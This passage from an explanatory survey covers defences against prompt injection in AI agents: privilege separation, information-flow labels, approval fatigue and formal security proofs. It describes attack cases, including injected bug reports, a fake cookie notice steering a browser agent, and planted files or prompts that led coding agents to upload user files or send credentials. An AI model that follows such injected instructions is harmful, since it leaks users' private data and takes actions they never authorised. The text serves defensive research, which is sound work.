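Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model defeats the design. The quarantined model's output can also deceive the user, perhaps by asking them to paste scrambled private data into a website. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises building this split into an agent as a rigid design choice.

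The map-reduce pattern applies the same idea to a collection of documents. A separate quarantined model reads each document and returns an answer in a restricted format. Ordinary code, or a model with tools, then combines the answers. If a user wants to send this month's invoices to the accounts department, each quarantined model only classifies its file as an invoice or not. A malicious file can get itself misclassified as an invoice, but it can't change the answer for any other file or make the agent send something else. The pattern doesn't suit tasks that require one model to read several documents together, such as finding contradictions between two reports.

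### Removing the user's message

The patterns above mostly depend on the user's message being safe, which it isn't if the user has pasted in an attacker's text or is the attacker. Context minimisation addresses this by deleting the message once the agent has used it. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to grant a huge discount. The model turns the message into a database query for current offers, the software deletes the message, and the model writes its reply from the query and the results.

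The customer's instruction is no longer there to influence the reply, though it could still have distorted the query. The reply also can't use anything the query left out. In a medical chatbot of this kind, the model would first summarise the patient's symptoms, and its explanation of the diagnosis would lack any detail missing from that summary.

### Two of the case studies

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten kinds of application. They reason about each design but don't report attack tests, so their conclusions depend on how well they analysed the data paths.

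One application is an assistant that sorts files on a personal computer, for example by moving all tax-related PDFs into one folder. The attacker controls the name or contents of at least one file. If the model has full access to the command line, it can do every task, but an attacker could take over the computer through any file it reads. Having users approve each command would be tedious, and many couldn't tell a harmful command from a harmless one. An action-selector would be safe, but the assistant would lose most of its ability to judge what a file is about.

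Plan-then-execute could limit the assistant to finding and moving files, but an injection could still misuse those commands to copy sensitive files to a public network drive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prefer to have a quarantined model check each file and answer yes or no, while a controlling model moves the files without reading them. A malicious file can then end up in the wrong folder, but it can't affect the other files. Since the attacker may also have written the file names, the controlling model should refer to files by number or variable.

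Another application is a software engineering agent that reads online documentation, installs packages (bundles of other people's code) and publishes changes. Instructions in the documentation or in outside code could make it write insecure code, install a malicious package or leak private data. User approval is again a weak defence, because instead of installing the malicious package itself, a hijacked agent can add a line of code that requires it, and the user may install the package when the program fails to run.

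In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, a quarantined model converts the documentation into a strictly formatted list of the available functions, with names limited to, for example, 30 characters. The coding agent sees only this list, so it loses the explanations and worked examples, which programmers often need. The guarantee is also weaker than in the file assistant, where only a yes or no gets through, because a function name is still text that an attacker may have written. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say only that an injection is unlikely to survive the formatting.

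### How much a bug-fixing agent needs to be told

Two later studies built bug-fixing agents and measured how much less useful the agents became as the channel between the two models narrowed. In both, the attacker hides an instruction in a bug report.

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues let only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list reach the privileged model. To fix a bug, a quarantined model reads the bug report and returns the bug's category and the numbers of the suspect files and lines. A planner that hasn't seen the report then examines the code and writes three possible repair plans. A judge that has seen the report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one, and the privileged model makes the repair.

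*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) allows short free-text hints instead. One agent reads everything and can send a hint of up to 100 characters before each step. A detector checks each hint before it reaches the other agent, which acts on the hints and never sees the bug report. Hu and colleagues also tested strict separation, in which the acting agent receives nothing from the report.

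Both studies used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but on different selections of tasks, so the table is most useful for comparing rows within a study. The attack success rate is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent carried out the planted instruction.

| Study | What the acting agent learns from the bug report | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob and colleagues | Everything | 68.3% | 98.9% |
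| Jacob and colleagues | Numbers and fixed choices | 45.0% | 0% |
| Hu and colleagues | Everything | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Hu and colleagues | Hints of up to 100 characters | 62.5% | 0% |

Under strict separation, the agent completed no tasks, as expected, since nobody had told it what to fix. When it could receive numbers and fixed choices, it kept about two-thirds of its original performance. In simpler applications, this restriction caused no measurable loss in performance. A scheduling agent that received only a list of proposed time slots arranged 91% of meetings, compared with 90% without the defence, and the attack success rate fell from 63% to 0%. A shopping agent that received two scores for each customer review also performed as well as it had without the defence.

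But a designer has to work out a suitable set of values for each application, and Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to find one for bug fixing. An attacker can still send the agent to the wrong file.

The hints preserved all of the performance, but they don't guarantee security. They are safe only if nobody can write a short injection that both evades the detector and persuades a strong model. Hu and colleagues tested this with an adaptive attack that forced the first agent to pass on a malicious hint, and it succeeded in 11 of 232 tasks, or 4.7%. When they reran those 11 tasks five times each, the attack never worked, so the successes depended partly on chance. An attacker who can file many bug reports could still keep trying until one works. Because of the cost, they didn't optimise the attack over a whole multi-step task, so a stronger one may exist.

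In both studies, the acting agent reads the code repository directly. The results therefore don't cover injections in outside code or documentation, which are the threat in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' case study.

### Whether general-purpose agents can have guarantees

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as agents and their defences depend on the current class of language models. They recommend building agents for particular applications and combining several patterns. For example, a designer can specify in advance the few kinds of information a scheduling agent needs from an email, but can't do this for an agent that might receive any request.

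Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are the strongest challenge to this view, because they seem to need constant contact with untrusted content. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent built on CaMeL, an earlier system that follows the code-then-execute pattern. The planner writes the whole program before it sees the screen, including branches for situations that might arise. As the program runs, quarantined models describe the screen and report whether it matches the plan, and software chooses the branch. The programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, and about half of their steps were fallbacks that went unused in a given run.

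Foerster and colleagues report that this design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. The figure comes from 109 tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence. With the defence, the agent solved 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on a single attempt. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the defence, because the undefended agent might also fail some of these tasks on another try, but a user who gets one attempt would still notice the difference.

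Success depended mainly on the quality of the planner, so as models improve, upfront planning should cover more tasks than it did in 2025 without weakening the protection. But the guarantee covers only which actions the program contains. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the program's routine for dismissing such notices clicked on it and opened the attacker's site. Neither of the two extra checks they tried reliably stopped this attack, which they call branch steering.

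Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, object that isolation also blocks legitimate actions. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The agent should act on the claim if it is true, but an agent that may never act on claims in emails will ignore genuine approvals too. They argue informally that no fixed policy can avoid both ignoring genuine claims and acting on false ones, because an attacker can always make a false claim that would justify the action if it were true.

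Their argument applies when the agent has no way to check the claim. In the refund case, the software could look up the approval in the company's own records, and the email would then only prompt the check. But many claims, such as a warning that an important client is about to leave, have no record to check against. For those, the designer has to choose between missing some genuine requests and accepting some false ones.

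*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design for Google's general-purpose browser agent in which the planning model still reads web pages. This lets the agent adapt to what it finds online and also lets an injection influence the planner. A second model, partly inspired by the dual LLM pattern, receives a description of each proposed action but not the page, and can veto actions that don't serve the user's goal. But the veto depends on that model's judgement, and an attacker who has taken over the planner can influence the proposal it checks. Chrome therefore also limits which sites the agent can use and asks the user to confirm purchases and messages.

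Such confirmations complicate comparisons with undefended agents. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that researchers usually test isolated agents without human help and compare them with undefended agents that can do anything without asking. In real products, undefended agents often need approval before each consequential action. An agent with firm rules about untrusted data needs approval only for actions that break the rules. On AgentDojo, a basic version of this approach reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the share of tasks completed. The test involved no attacks and assumed that a person would approve every flagged action in a successful run.

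Kolluri and colleagues also let the agent ask the user to vouch for a piece of outside text. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This allows the kind of task that a fixed plan rules out. But the approval also covers any hidden text in the email, so a lot depends on this one decision. The software can ask at the right moment only if it has tracked which data came from outside.

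## Labelling data by origin and checking each action

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and who may see it. Software labels the data, updates the labels as the agent combines data, and checks them before each action. Computer scientists developed the method for ordinary programs in the 1970s, and several groups have since adapted it to agents. These agents can choose each step as they go, without a fixed plan, and the software intervenes only when the labels show that an action might be unsafe.

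### Labels and how they combine

An integrity label records whether an attacker could have written or altered the data. In the simplest scheme, it is either trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label records who may read the data. It can be just public or secret, but Costa and colleagues also use sets of permitted readers, such as the sender and recipients of an email.

When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result carries the restrictions of both labels. This operation is called a join. Anything that draws on untrusted data is untrusted. If one input has the reader set A and the other has B, the result has the reader set A ∩ B, because only people who may read both inputs may read it.

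Suppose the Project X search finds two emails. One is from Ann, a colleague, to the user and the manager, and the other is from an outsider to the user alone. The company trusts mail from its own staff.

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's email | Trusted | Ann, the user, the manager |
| Outsider's email | Untrusted | The outsider, the user |
| Anything that draws on both | Untrusted | The user |

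Language models make labels hard to track precisely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a model processes its context as one stream of tokens that may combine several sources, so the software can't easily determine which source shaped a particular output. The safe assumption is that all of them did. The software therefore keeps one label for the whole context, combines it with the label of each new message, and applies the result to everything the model produces. Costa and colleagues mention less cautious methods, including one that identifies which messages influenced a response and regenerates the response from those alone.

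### Two rules for tool calls

Before executing a tool call, the software compares the labels with a policy. No model takes part in this check, so clever wording in an email can't change the outcome. The two basic policies, in the terms that Kolluri and colleagues use, are:

- Trusted action: the agent may make a call only if the model decided on it in a trusted context.
- Permitted flow: the agent may send data only to people in the data's set of permitted readers.

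Suppose a simple agent has read both emails, so its context has the label in the last row of the table. The outsider's email causes the model to make a call that would forward private mail to the outsider. The software blocks the call because it breaks both the trusted-action policy, since the context is untrusted, and the permitted-flow policy, since the outsider is not a permitted reader.

But the same agent can't send the summary to the manager either, because the context is still untrusted and the manager isn't permitted to read anything that draws on the outsider's email. An outsider could therefore block the summary by sending a single harmless message.

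A designer can require either policy or both. Permitted flow alone keeps private data among people who may already see it, but doesn't prevent an injection from choosing the action. Accepting either policy lets users share data with someone new, on the assumption that a request made in a trusted context is intentional. In their tests, Costa and colleagues accepted either policy for sending email, required a trusted action for paying money or deleting files, and required both policies for adding people to a calendar event.

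### FIDES

FIDES, an agent that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025, can send the summary because it keeps the outsider's email out of the planning model's context. Like the dual LLM pattern, it hides text in variables and has a quarantined model read them. But it hides a tool result only if adding that result would make the context's label stricter. In the version they tested, only untrusted data triggered hiding.

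For Project X, FIDES would work like this:

1. The planner requests the mail search. The software shows it Ann's email and puts the outsider's email in a variable.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise both. The software stores the summary in a second variable, which is untrusted and which only the user may read.
3. The planner requests an email to the manager with the second variable as the body. The planner has seen nothing untrusted, so the call counts as a trusted action and the software sends the email.

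The outsider can still falsify the summary. A stricter policy could require every argument of the call to be trusted, but that would block the summary too. A sensible compromise is to require a trusted recipient and allow an untrusted body. The policies in the tests did not check the integrity of any argument.

The planner can also read a variable's contents, but doing so makes the planner's own context untrusted, and the software blocks many consequential actions for the rest of the task. To avoid this, the planner can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a list. FIDES includes the type of answer in the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no but reject untrusted free text.

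Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with a fixed attack that assumes the attacker knows the agent's tools. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner using GPT-4o, and 21 succeeded against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either.

That zero comes from a manual recount. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with the checks on. According to Costa and colleagues, such discrepancies arise when AgentDojo counts a call that the software blocked, when the policies allow the attacker's action, or when the attack changes only the text the user sees. An attacker who only wants the agent to recommend a particular hotel can therefore still succeed.

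The wording of an attack makes no difference to the policy check, so testing with a fixed attack is less of a weakness here than it would be for a detector. The labels are a bigger concern. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. This tests the mechanism cleanly, but real developers have to label their data without knowing where attacks will appear.

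The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over AgentDojo's four settings. Both models are now out of date.

| Planner | Policy checks | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Basic | On | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES | Off | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| FIDES | On | 50.0% | 60.8% |

With the checks on for both planners, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1. It still completed far fewer than the basic planner without checks. If each task counts equally, the unprotected planner completed about 82% of tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 52% for FIDES with checks. This matches the loss of up to 30% on AgentDojo that Kolluri and colleagues attribute to deterministic policies, which ordinary code enforces the same way every time.

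Some of this loss comes from the model rather than the policies. GPT-4o often confused variable names or read untrusted data it didn't need, while o1 handled variables better. The design also matters. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes ELBA, an agent whose helper models can keep calling tools after they read untrusted data, within limits set by the labels. On AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, ELBA completed roughly twice as many as CaMeL when both enforced their policies.

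### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contains. An example is summarising the three latest emails and sending the summary to a colleague. In a data-dependent task, the agent must know something about the data before it can choose its next action. An example is checking three emails for a meeting request and creating a calendar event if there is one.

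These tasks conflict with the trusted-action policy because the planner must act on what it learns from untrusted text. They make up more than 40% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, but at most 10% of its workspace and travel tasks. With GPT-4o, turning on the checks lowered FIDES's score by 12.5 percentage points in banking and 16.2 in Slack, compared with 4.5 in workspace and 9 in travel.

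To handle the meeting request, FIDES can have the quarantined model return a yes or no for whether any email contains a request to meet. The planner sees only that answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model stores the details in a variable and the planner creates the event. An attacker can still make the planner create a fake event, but can't make it do anything else.

This doesn't work for many of the banking tasks, which ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, because a yes or no can't convey what those instructions are. If the planner reads the file itself, the software blocks the payment, as the policy requires. The planner can't tell the user's genuine bill from one an attacker has altered, and both carry the same labels.

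Sometimes the planner succeeds using only the trusted part of the data. One task asked it to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It could see the transactions' dates and amounts, which were trusted, but not their descriptions. GPT-4o decided that one large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description, so the context stayed trusted. The benchmark counted this as a success, though a large payment could easily have been legitimate.

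Restrictions also accumulate over a long task, a problem known as label creep, because a join can make a label stricter but never looser. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studied label creep by simulating teams of agents without language models. Each agent kept the strictest label it had encountered, even if it had only passed the data with that label on to another agent.

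The spread of labels depended partly on how the team was arranged. In a 20-call task with four sensitive tool calls, the share of calls made under a sensitive label was about 5 percentage points higher when everything went through one coordinator than when all the agents could talk directly. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also limited the spread. Using more agents slowed it, but in some arrangements the number of connections to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement reliably prevented label creep, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a way to relax labels. Their simulation didn't include one, and it measured how far labels spread, not how many tasks failed.

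### Counting approvals as a cost

Undefended agents in real products also stop to ask for approval, so in February 2026 Kolluri and colleagues proposed two measures that count these interruptions. Both use v, the number of calls in a task that need a person's approval.

HITL load, from "human in the loop", is the total of v over all the tasks that the agent completes. TCR@k, the task completion rate with at most k approvals, is

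TCR@k = (number of completed tasks with v ≤ k) / (number of all tasks)

Suppose an agent attempts five tasks and completes four, which need 0, 0, 1 and 3 approvals. Its HITL load is 4, and its TCR@0, TCR@1 and TCR@3 are 40%, 60% and 80%.

Kolluri and colleagues then built PRUDENTIA, which uses the same enforcement as FIDES but tells the planner about the labels and policies. Before looking inside a variable, the planner must explain why it needs to and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. It can then avoid reading untrusted text when doing so would cause a later step to be blocked.

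The table compares three agents on AgentDojo without attacks. The basic agent asks for approval before every consequential action, while the other two ask only when a call breaks a policy.

| Model | Agent | Completed with unlimited approvals | HITL load | Completed with no approvals (TCR@0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Basic | 62.5% | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| o3-mini | FIDES | 64.3% | 18.8 | 50.1% |
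| o3-mini | PRUDENTIA | 69.8% | 16.4 | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | Basic | 70.1% | 48.6 | 32.8% |
| o4-mini | FIDES | 75.7% | 36.8 | 53.2% |
| o4-mini | PRUDENTIA | 73.2% | 19.2 | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5 | PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 72.2% | 59.4 | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 56.3% | 7.8 | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o | PRUDENTIA | 61.4% | 23.8 | 42.5% |

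Kolluri and colleagues report their main results for o3-mini and o4-mini. With these models, PRUDENTIA needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES, and completed up to 9 percentage points more tasks when no approvals were allowed. PRUDENTIA did much better with GPT-5, completing 72.7% of tasks without any approvals, about as many as the basic agent completed with unlimited approvals. On this benchmark, at least, a capable planner that was given the rules recovered nearly all of the lost performance.

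With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA did worse than FIDES on both HITL load and TCR@0. Part of the gap in HITL load arises because the measure ignores unfinished tasks. An agent can therefore lower its HITL load, but not improve its TCR@k, by failing at tasks that need approval.

PRUDENTIA also costs more to run. With GPT-4o, an average task cost between 3.9 and 6.3 US cents depending on the setting, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES and about 0.4 to 1.1 cents for a basic agent with label checks. Kolluri and colleagues did not try to reduce these costs.

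PRUDENTIA was also tested on WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, where it needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. But the user tasks in WASP only involve commenting or voting on a post, so the agent never has to read what strangers have written.

### Endorsing data or approving calls

When a user vouches for outside text, such as the email with the ten-item to-do list, PRUDENTIA relabels the text from untrusted to trusted. This is called endorsement, and for the to-do list it replaces ten separate approvals.

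The ten approvals give the user ten chances to notice something wrong, such as a payment to a stranger, while the endorsement gives them only one, before the agent has proposed any action. If the endorsed email contains a hidden instruction, the permitted-flow policy may not stop it. This is because PRUDENTIA lets an agent send data out if the call satisfies either policy, and the context counts as trusted after the endorsement.

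Endorsement is therefore best for data that the user can read in full and whose source they can verify. For a long document or a web page with hidden text, approving individual calls is safer, provided the user keeps reading each request carefully.

Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users relax confidentiality labels in the same way. Whether sharing private data is acceptable often depends on the recipient and the circumstances, so they prefer to have the user approve each call that would share it.

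### What people do with approval requests

HITL load treats every approval as a careful decision, but Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests and paid less attention as the requests mounted up.

Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A later experiment, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), is stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, in each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

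This decline is usually called approval fatigue. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Reducing the number of requests would not by itself make human approval a reliable defence. The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, and may have been less careful than they would be at work.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because the study supported its decision to replace most approvals with a classifier. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. As a detector, it can't guarantee protection, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

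Permission requests may be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script, for example, may look routine whatever the script contains. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of proposed plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may be easier to judge, although users can also reject one simply because they want something different.

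Tired users also create rules that approve future requests automatically. Nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code have written one for shell commands, and most of these rules let the agent run almost anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that such choices silently widen what the agent trusts. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to deliver, so vendors shouldn't take it as permission to stop asking.

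*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) concludes that reducing approval requests helps only if the important ones remain. Labels offer a principled way to choose which requests to keep, but commercial products have been slow to adopt them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the agents it evaluated mostly relied on the user's approval or on a second model that reviews each action.

### Extending labels to shell commands

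FIDES and PRUDENTIA work with tools whose effects are easy to predict, such as one that sends email. A shell command is harder to check in advance because it can start other programs, read any number of files and contact any server. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) solves this by monitoring what a command does while it runs.

Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox. The command starts with the label of the agent's context, and Flowsh combines this with the label of every file the command opens and every server it connects to. Changes to files go into a temporary layer. When the command finishes, Flowsh either applies the changes or asks the user to accept or reject them as a group. It can't undo a network request, so it checks each one before sending it. If it blocks a request, the agent can ask for approval and try again.

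The software also saves the command's final label with every file it changes. If an agent saves a note after reading an untrusted web page, the note is still labelled untrusted when another session opens it weeks later. This closes a gap in per-session rules such as Meta's Rule of Two, provided the agent's memory is stored in files that Flowsh monitors.

In one example, a user asks an agent to compare published papers with a confidential design document. One paper contains an instruction to install a program that would send the document to an attacker. Flowsh lets the agent download and search the papers without approval. It requires approval only when the agent tries to install and run the program, and the request shows which protected files would change and what data could leak.

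Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and programming tasks, running each three times. Some runs had an ideal approver who refused everything the attack had influenced and accepted everything else. The other runs had no approver. In the attack tests, they assumed that once the planted text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model produced, so the results don't depend on how persuasive the text was.

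| Defence | Completed, ideal approver | Approvals per completed task | Completed, no approver | Attack success rate, no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox (allows everything) | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| Labels on the agent's context only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

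With the ideal approver, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than the lax sandbox, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. In 39 of 45 runs in which the agent was under attack, the first approval request was for the attack itself, so the user would not yet have been tired by earlier requests.

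But Kim and colleagues did not test whether the extra information helps real users decide. If users refused only 17% of dangerous requests, as the testers did early in their sessions, most of the attacks would go ahead. Flowsh's results without an approver, where it completed 58.8% of tasks, are therefore a safer guide to what it can guarantee.

Nearly all of that loss came from tasks that needed both untrusted and private data. Without an approver, Flowsh completed only 6 of 27 such runs, compared with all 18 that used only trusted data and all 6 that combined untrusted data with public data. The lethal trifecta is a warning about this combination. Labels locate the conflict more precisely than a sandbox can, but they don't remove it.

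Flowsh also slows the agent down. A single shell command took between 0.4 and 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the lax sandbox. Whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer and used 17% to 55% more tokens. Flowsh also ends every process when a command finishes, so an agent can't leave a server running. This caused 21 of the 86 failures on Terminal-Bench with the ideal approver.

### The work of writing labels and policies

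All of these results assume correct labels and suitable policies. For AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues wrote software to label each tool's results and chose a policy for each of 27 tools. A company would have to do the same for its own tools and revise this work whenever it added one. Flowsh needs labels for files and servers, and rules about where data with each label may go. Kim and colleagues set the file labels separately for each of their office and programming tasks.

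Some labels are easy to infer. An email lists its sender and recipients, and mail servers can often verify the sender's address. But if the recipients have shared the email more widely, the reader set will be too small and the agent will refuse some harmless requests. Labels that are too permissive are more dangerous. If the software marks an attacker's text as trusted, the policy check will approve any action the model takes because of that text, with no visible sign of a problem.

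Developers could let a detector relabel untrusted documents as trusted. This would save work and let the agent complete more tasks, but an attacker who got past the detector would also get past the policies. Costa and colleagues warn against weakening the guarantee too much in this way.

Labels can also be too coarse. Flowsh gives each server one label, so everything on GitHub is equally trusted, whoever wrote it. Outgoing data has the same problem. Anthropic describes an attack on its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, in which a planted file contained the attacker's own access key for Anthropic's service. The agent used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was Anthropic. A reader set that named only the server would also have allowed it. Anthropic fixed the problem by checking whose account each request used.

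The usual labels also treat the user's own message as trusted. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested this assumption by sending an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps and an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A policy that requires only trusted action would have allowed this if the credentials file also counted as trusted. A policy that also requires permitted flow would have blocked it, but the agent would then have to ask whenever a user really wanted to share private data with someone new.

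## What can be proved about a design, whatever the model does

A proof can cover every attack that fits a stated threat model, including ones nobody has invented yet. Benchmarks cover only attacks that somebody has tried, and some defences that scored well on them have failed against adaptive attacks. But to prove anything, the designer first has to define what counts as a failure, which is hard for an agent whose job is to read email from strangers and act on it.

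### Why the classical definition rejects useful agents

Noninterference is the standard definition of keeping secrets in a system. It requires that the outputs an attacker can see stay the same whatever the secret inputs are. For an email agent, this means that nothing in its messages to the attacker may depend on the user's private data.

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (November 2026), Brijesh Dongol describes an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times. The user wants this, but the assistant violates noninterference because its replies depend on a private calendar. A designer could list the permitted disclosures, but each task would need its own list.

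Researchers can still prove a form of noninterference if designers mark the exceptions. *The LLMbda Calculus* presents a small programming language in which every value carries labels for secrecy and origin. Its main theorem, verified in the proof checker Lean, covers every agent written in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, whereas the theorem for FIDES covers only one fixed agent loop. A program in the language must use an explicit command to endorse untrusted data, and a reviewer can find and question that command.

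On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in this language resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. The theorem guarantees that the labels follow the data, but not that the developer's policies are suitable.

### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

Dongol proposes a different standard, relative security, which needs no list of permitted disclosures. It compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, the software that allows or denies each tool call. The reference agent's model reads emails as data but never follows instructions in them. Leaks that both agents have are treated as part of the task, so only the agent's other leaks count against the design.

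The idea comes from work on Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks on processors that run instructions early to save time. *Relative security* (Derrick, Dongol and Edmonds, 2025) compares the leaks that early execution makes possible with those that exist without it.

For agents, the definition starts from two runs, r₁ and r₂. They form a leak if the attacker supplies the same content in both but observes different results:

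Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

The difference must come from the user's private data, so the attacker has learned something about that data. An agent is relatively secure if, for every such pair, the reference agent also has a pair of runs that lets the attacker distinguish the same two sets of secrets. The reference agent must start with the same memory and trusted inputs, but the attacker may send it different content, such as a real meeting request instead of an injection.

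The proofs assume the worst possible model. The attacker decides which text the model treats as an instruction, when it follows that instruction and which tool it calls. The call can include anything in the agent's memory. Under this assumption, spotlighting fails with any marker because a model could follow instructions in the text despite the marker, though real models may still treat marked text as data.

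### The summariser and the fence theorem

Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It also has a tool for fetching web pages, which this task doesn't need. The email contains an instruction to fetch a page from an attacker's server, using a web address that includes the account number. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker learns the number. The reference agent never fetches a page, whatever the email contains, so Alice's agent is not relatively secure.

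In the fenced summariser, the monitor revokes the fetching tool when the agent reads the email. The model can still request the page, but the monitor refuses and the attacker sees nothing. Dongol calls this revocation a fence, and proves that a fence makes an agent relatively secure with any plan if four conditions hold:

- By the first untrusted read, the monitor has revoked every tool that an injection could call.
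- Nothing restores any of those tools later in the run.
- Each injection leads to a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so its timing can't depend on the user's secrets or on the monitor's responses.

The proof compares the two agents step by step. They differ only when the real agent makes an injected call, which it can do only after untrusted text has entered its context, when the monitor denies every such call. A denial changes neither the monitor's state nor the data the plan uses, so the reference agent can wait during that step. The two agents take all other steps together, and the attacker sees the same messages from both. For leaks, the theorem makes precise the principle of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that untrusted content must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

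A fence can also take away tools that the plan needs. If the Project X agent lost its mail tool when it read an outsider's email, it could not send the summary. A designer could treat mail to each recipient as a separate tool and revoke all except mail to the manager. The theorem would then cover injected attempts to email anyone else, but not an injected message to the manager.

Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent has the same monitor and loses the same tools. A monitor that blocks every call satisfies relative security, so the designer has to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

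### Where to put the fence

The plan can also set the fence itself by calling a lock that revokes the sending tool. A fence just before the leaking instruction is enough on a processor but not for an agent, because an injection adds its own leaking call, which the model can make at any point after reading the injection. The table shows the effect of the lock's position.

| Design | Order of steps | What an injection can send to the attacker |
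|---|---|---|
| Late fence | Read the email, read a secret, lock | The secret |
| Middle fence | Read the email, lock, read a secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
| Early fence | Lock, then read the email | Nothing |

An agent that handles one request after another eventually needs its revoked tools restored. In one of Dongol's examples, a new trusted report restores the sending tool while an earlier email is still in the context. The model then follows the email's instructions and sends the new report to the attacker. Starting a fresh model session before restoring the tools prevents this only if it clears everything the model has kept from untrusted content. Stored memory must therefore also count as untrusted, so loading it must revoke the tools again.

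For agents that run indefinitely, the theorem also requires that the model doesn't obey injections forever. Otherwise the plan might never advance.

The limit to single calls matters because a longer injection can leak data without calling a tool. Suppose a plan reads a secret and an email, then sends the email's text back to its author. An injected program could replace the stored text with the secret, and the plan would then send the secret to the email's author. If the software runs injected programs on a temporary copy of the memory and discards their changes, the fence works again, provided it blocks injected reads as well as calls.

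The fixed schedule may matter less if a fence denies every injected call and the attacker can't see the denials. The timing of the model's attempts should then make no difference, but Dongol leaves that case for future work, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

### Approving a tool or an exact message

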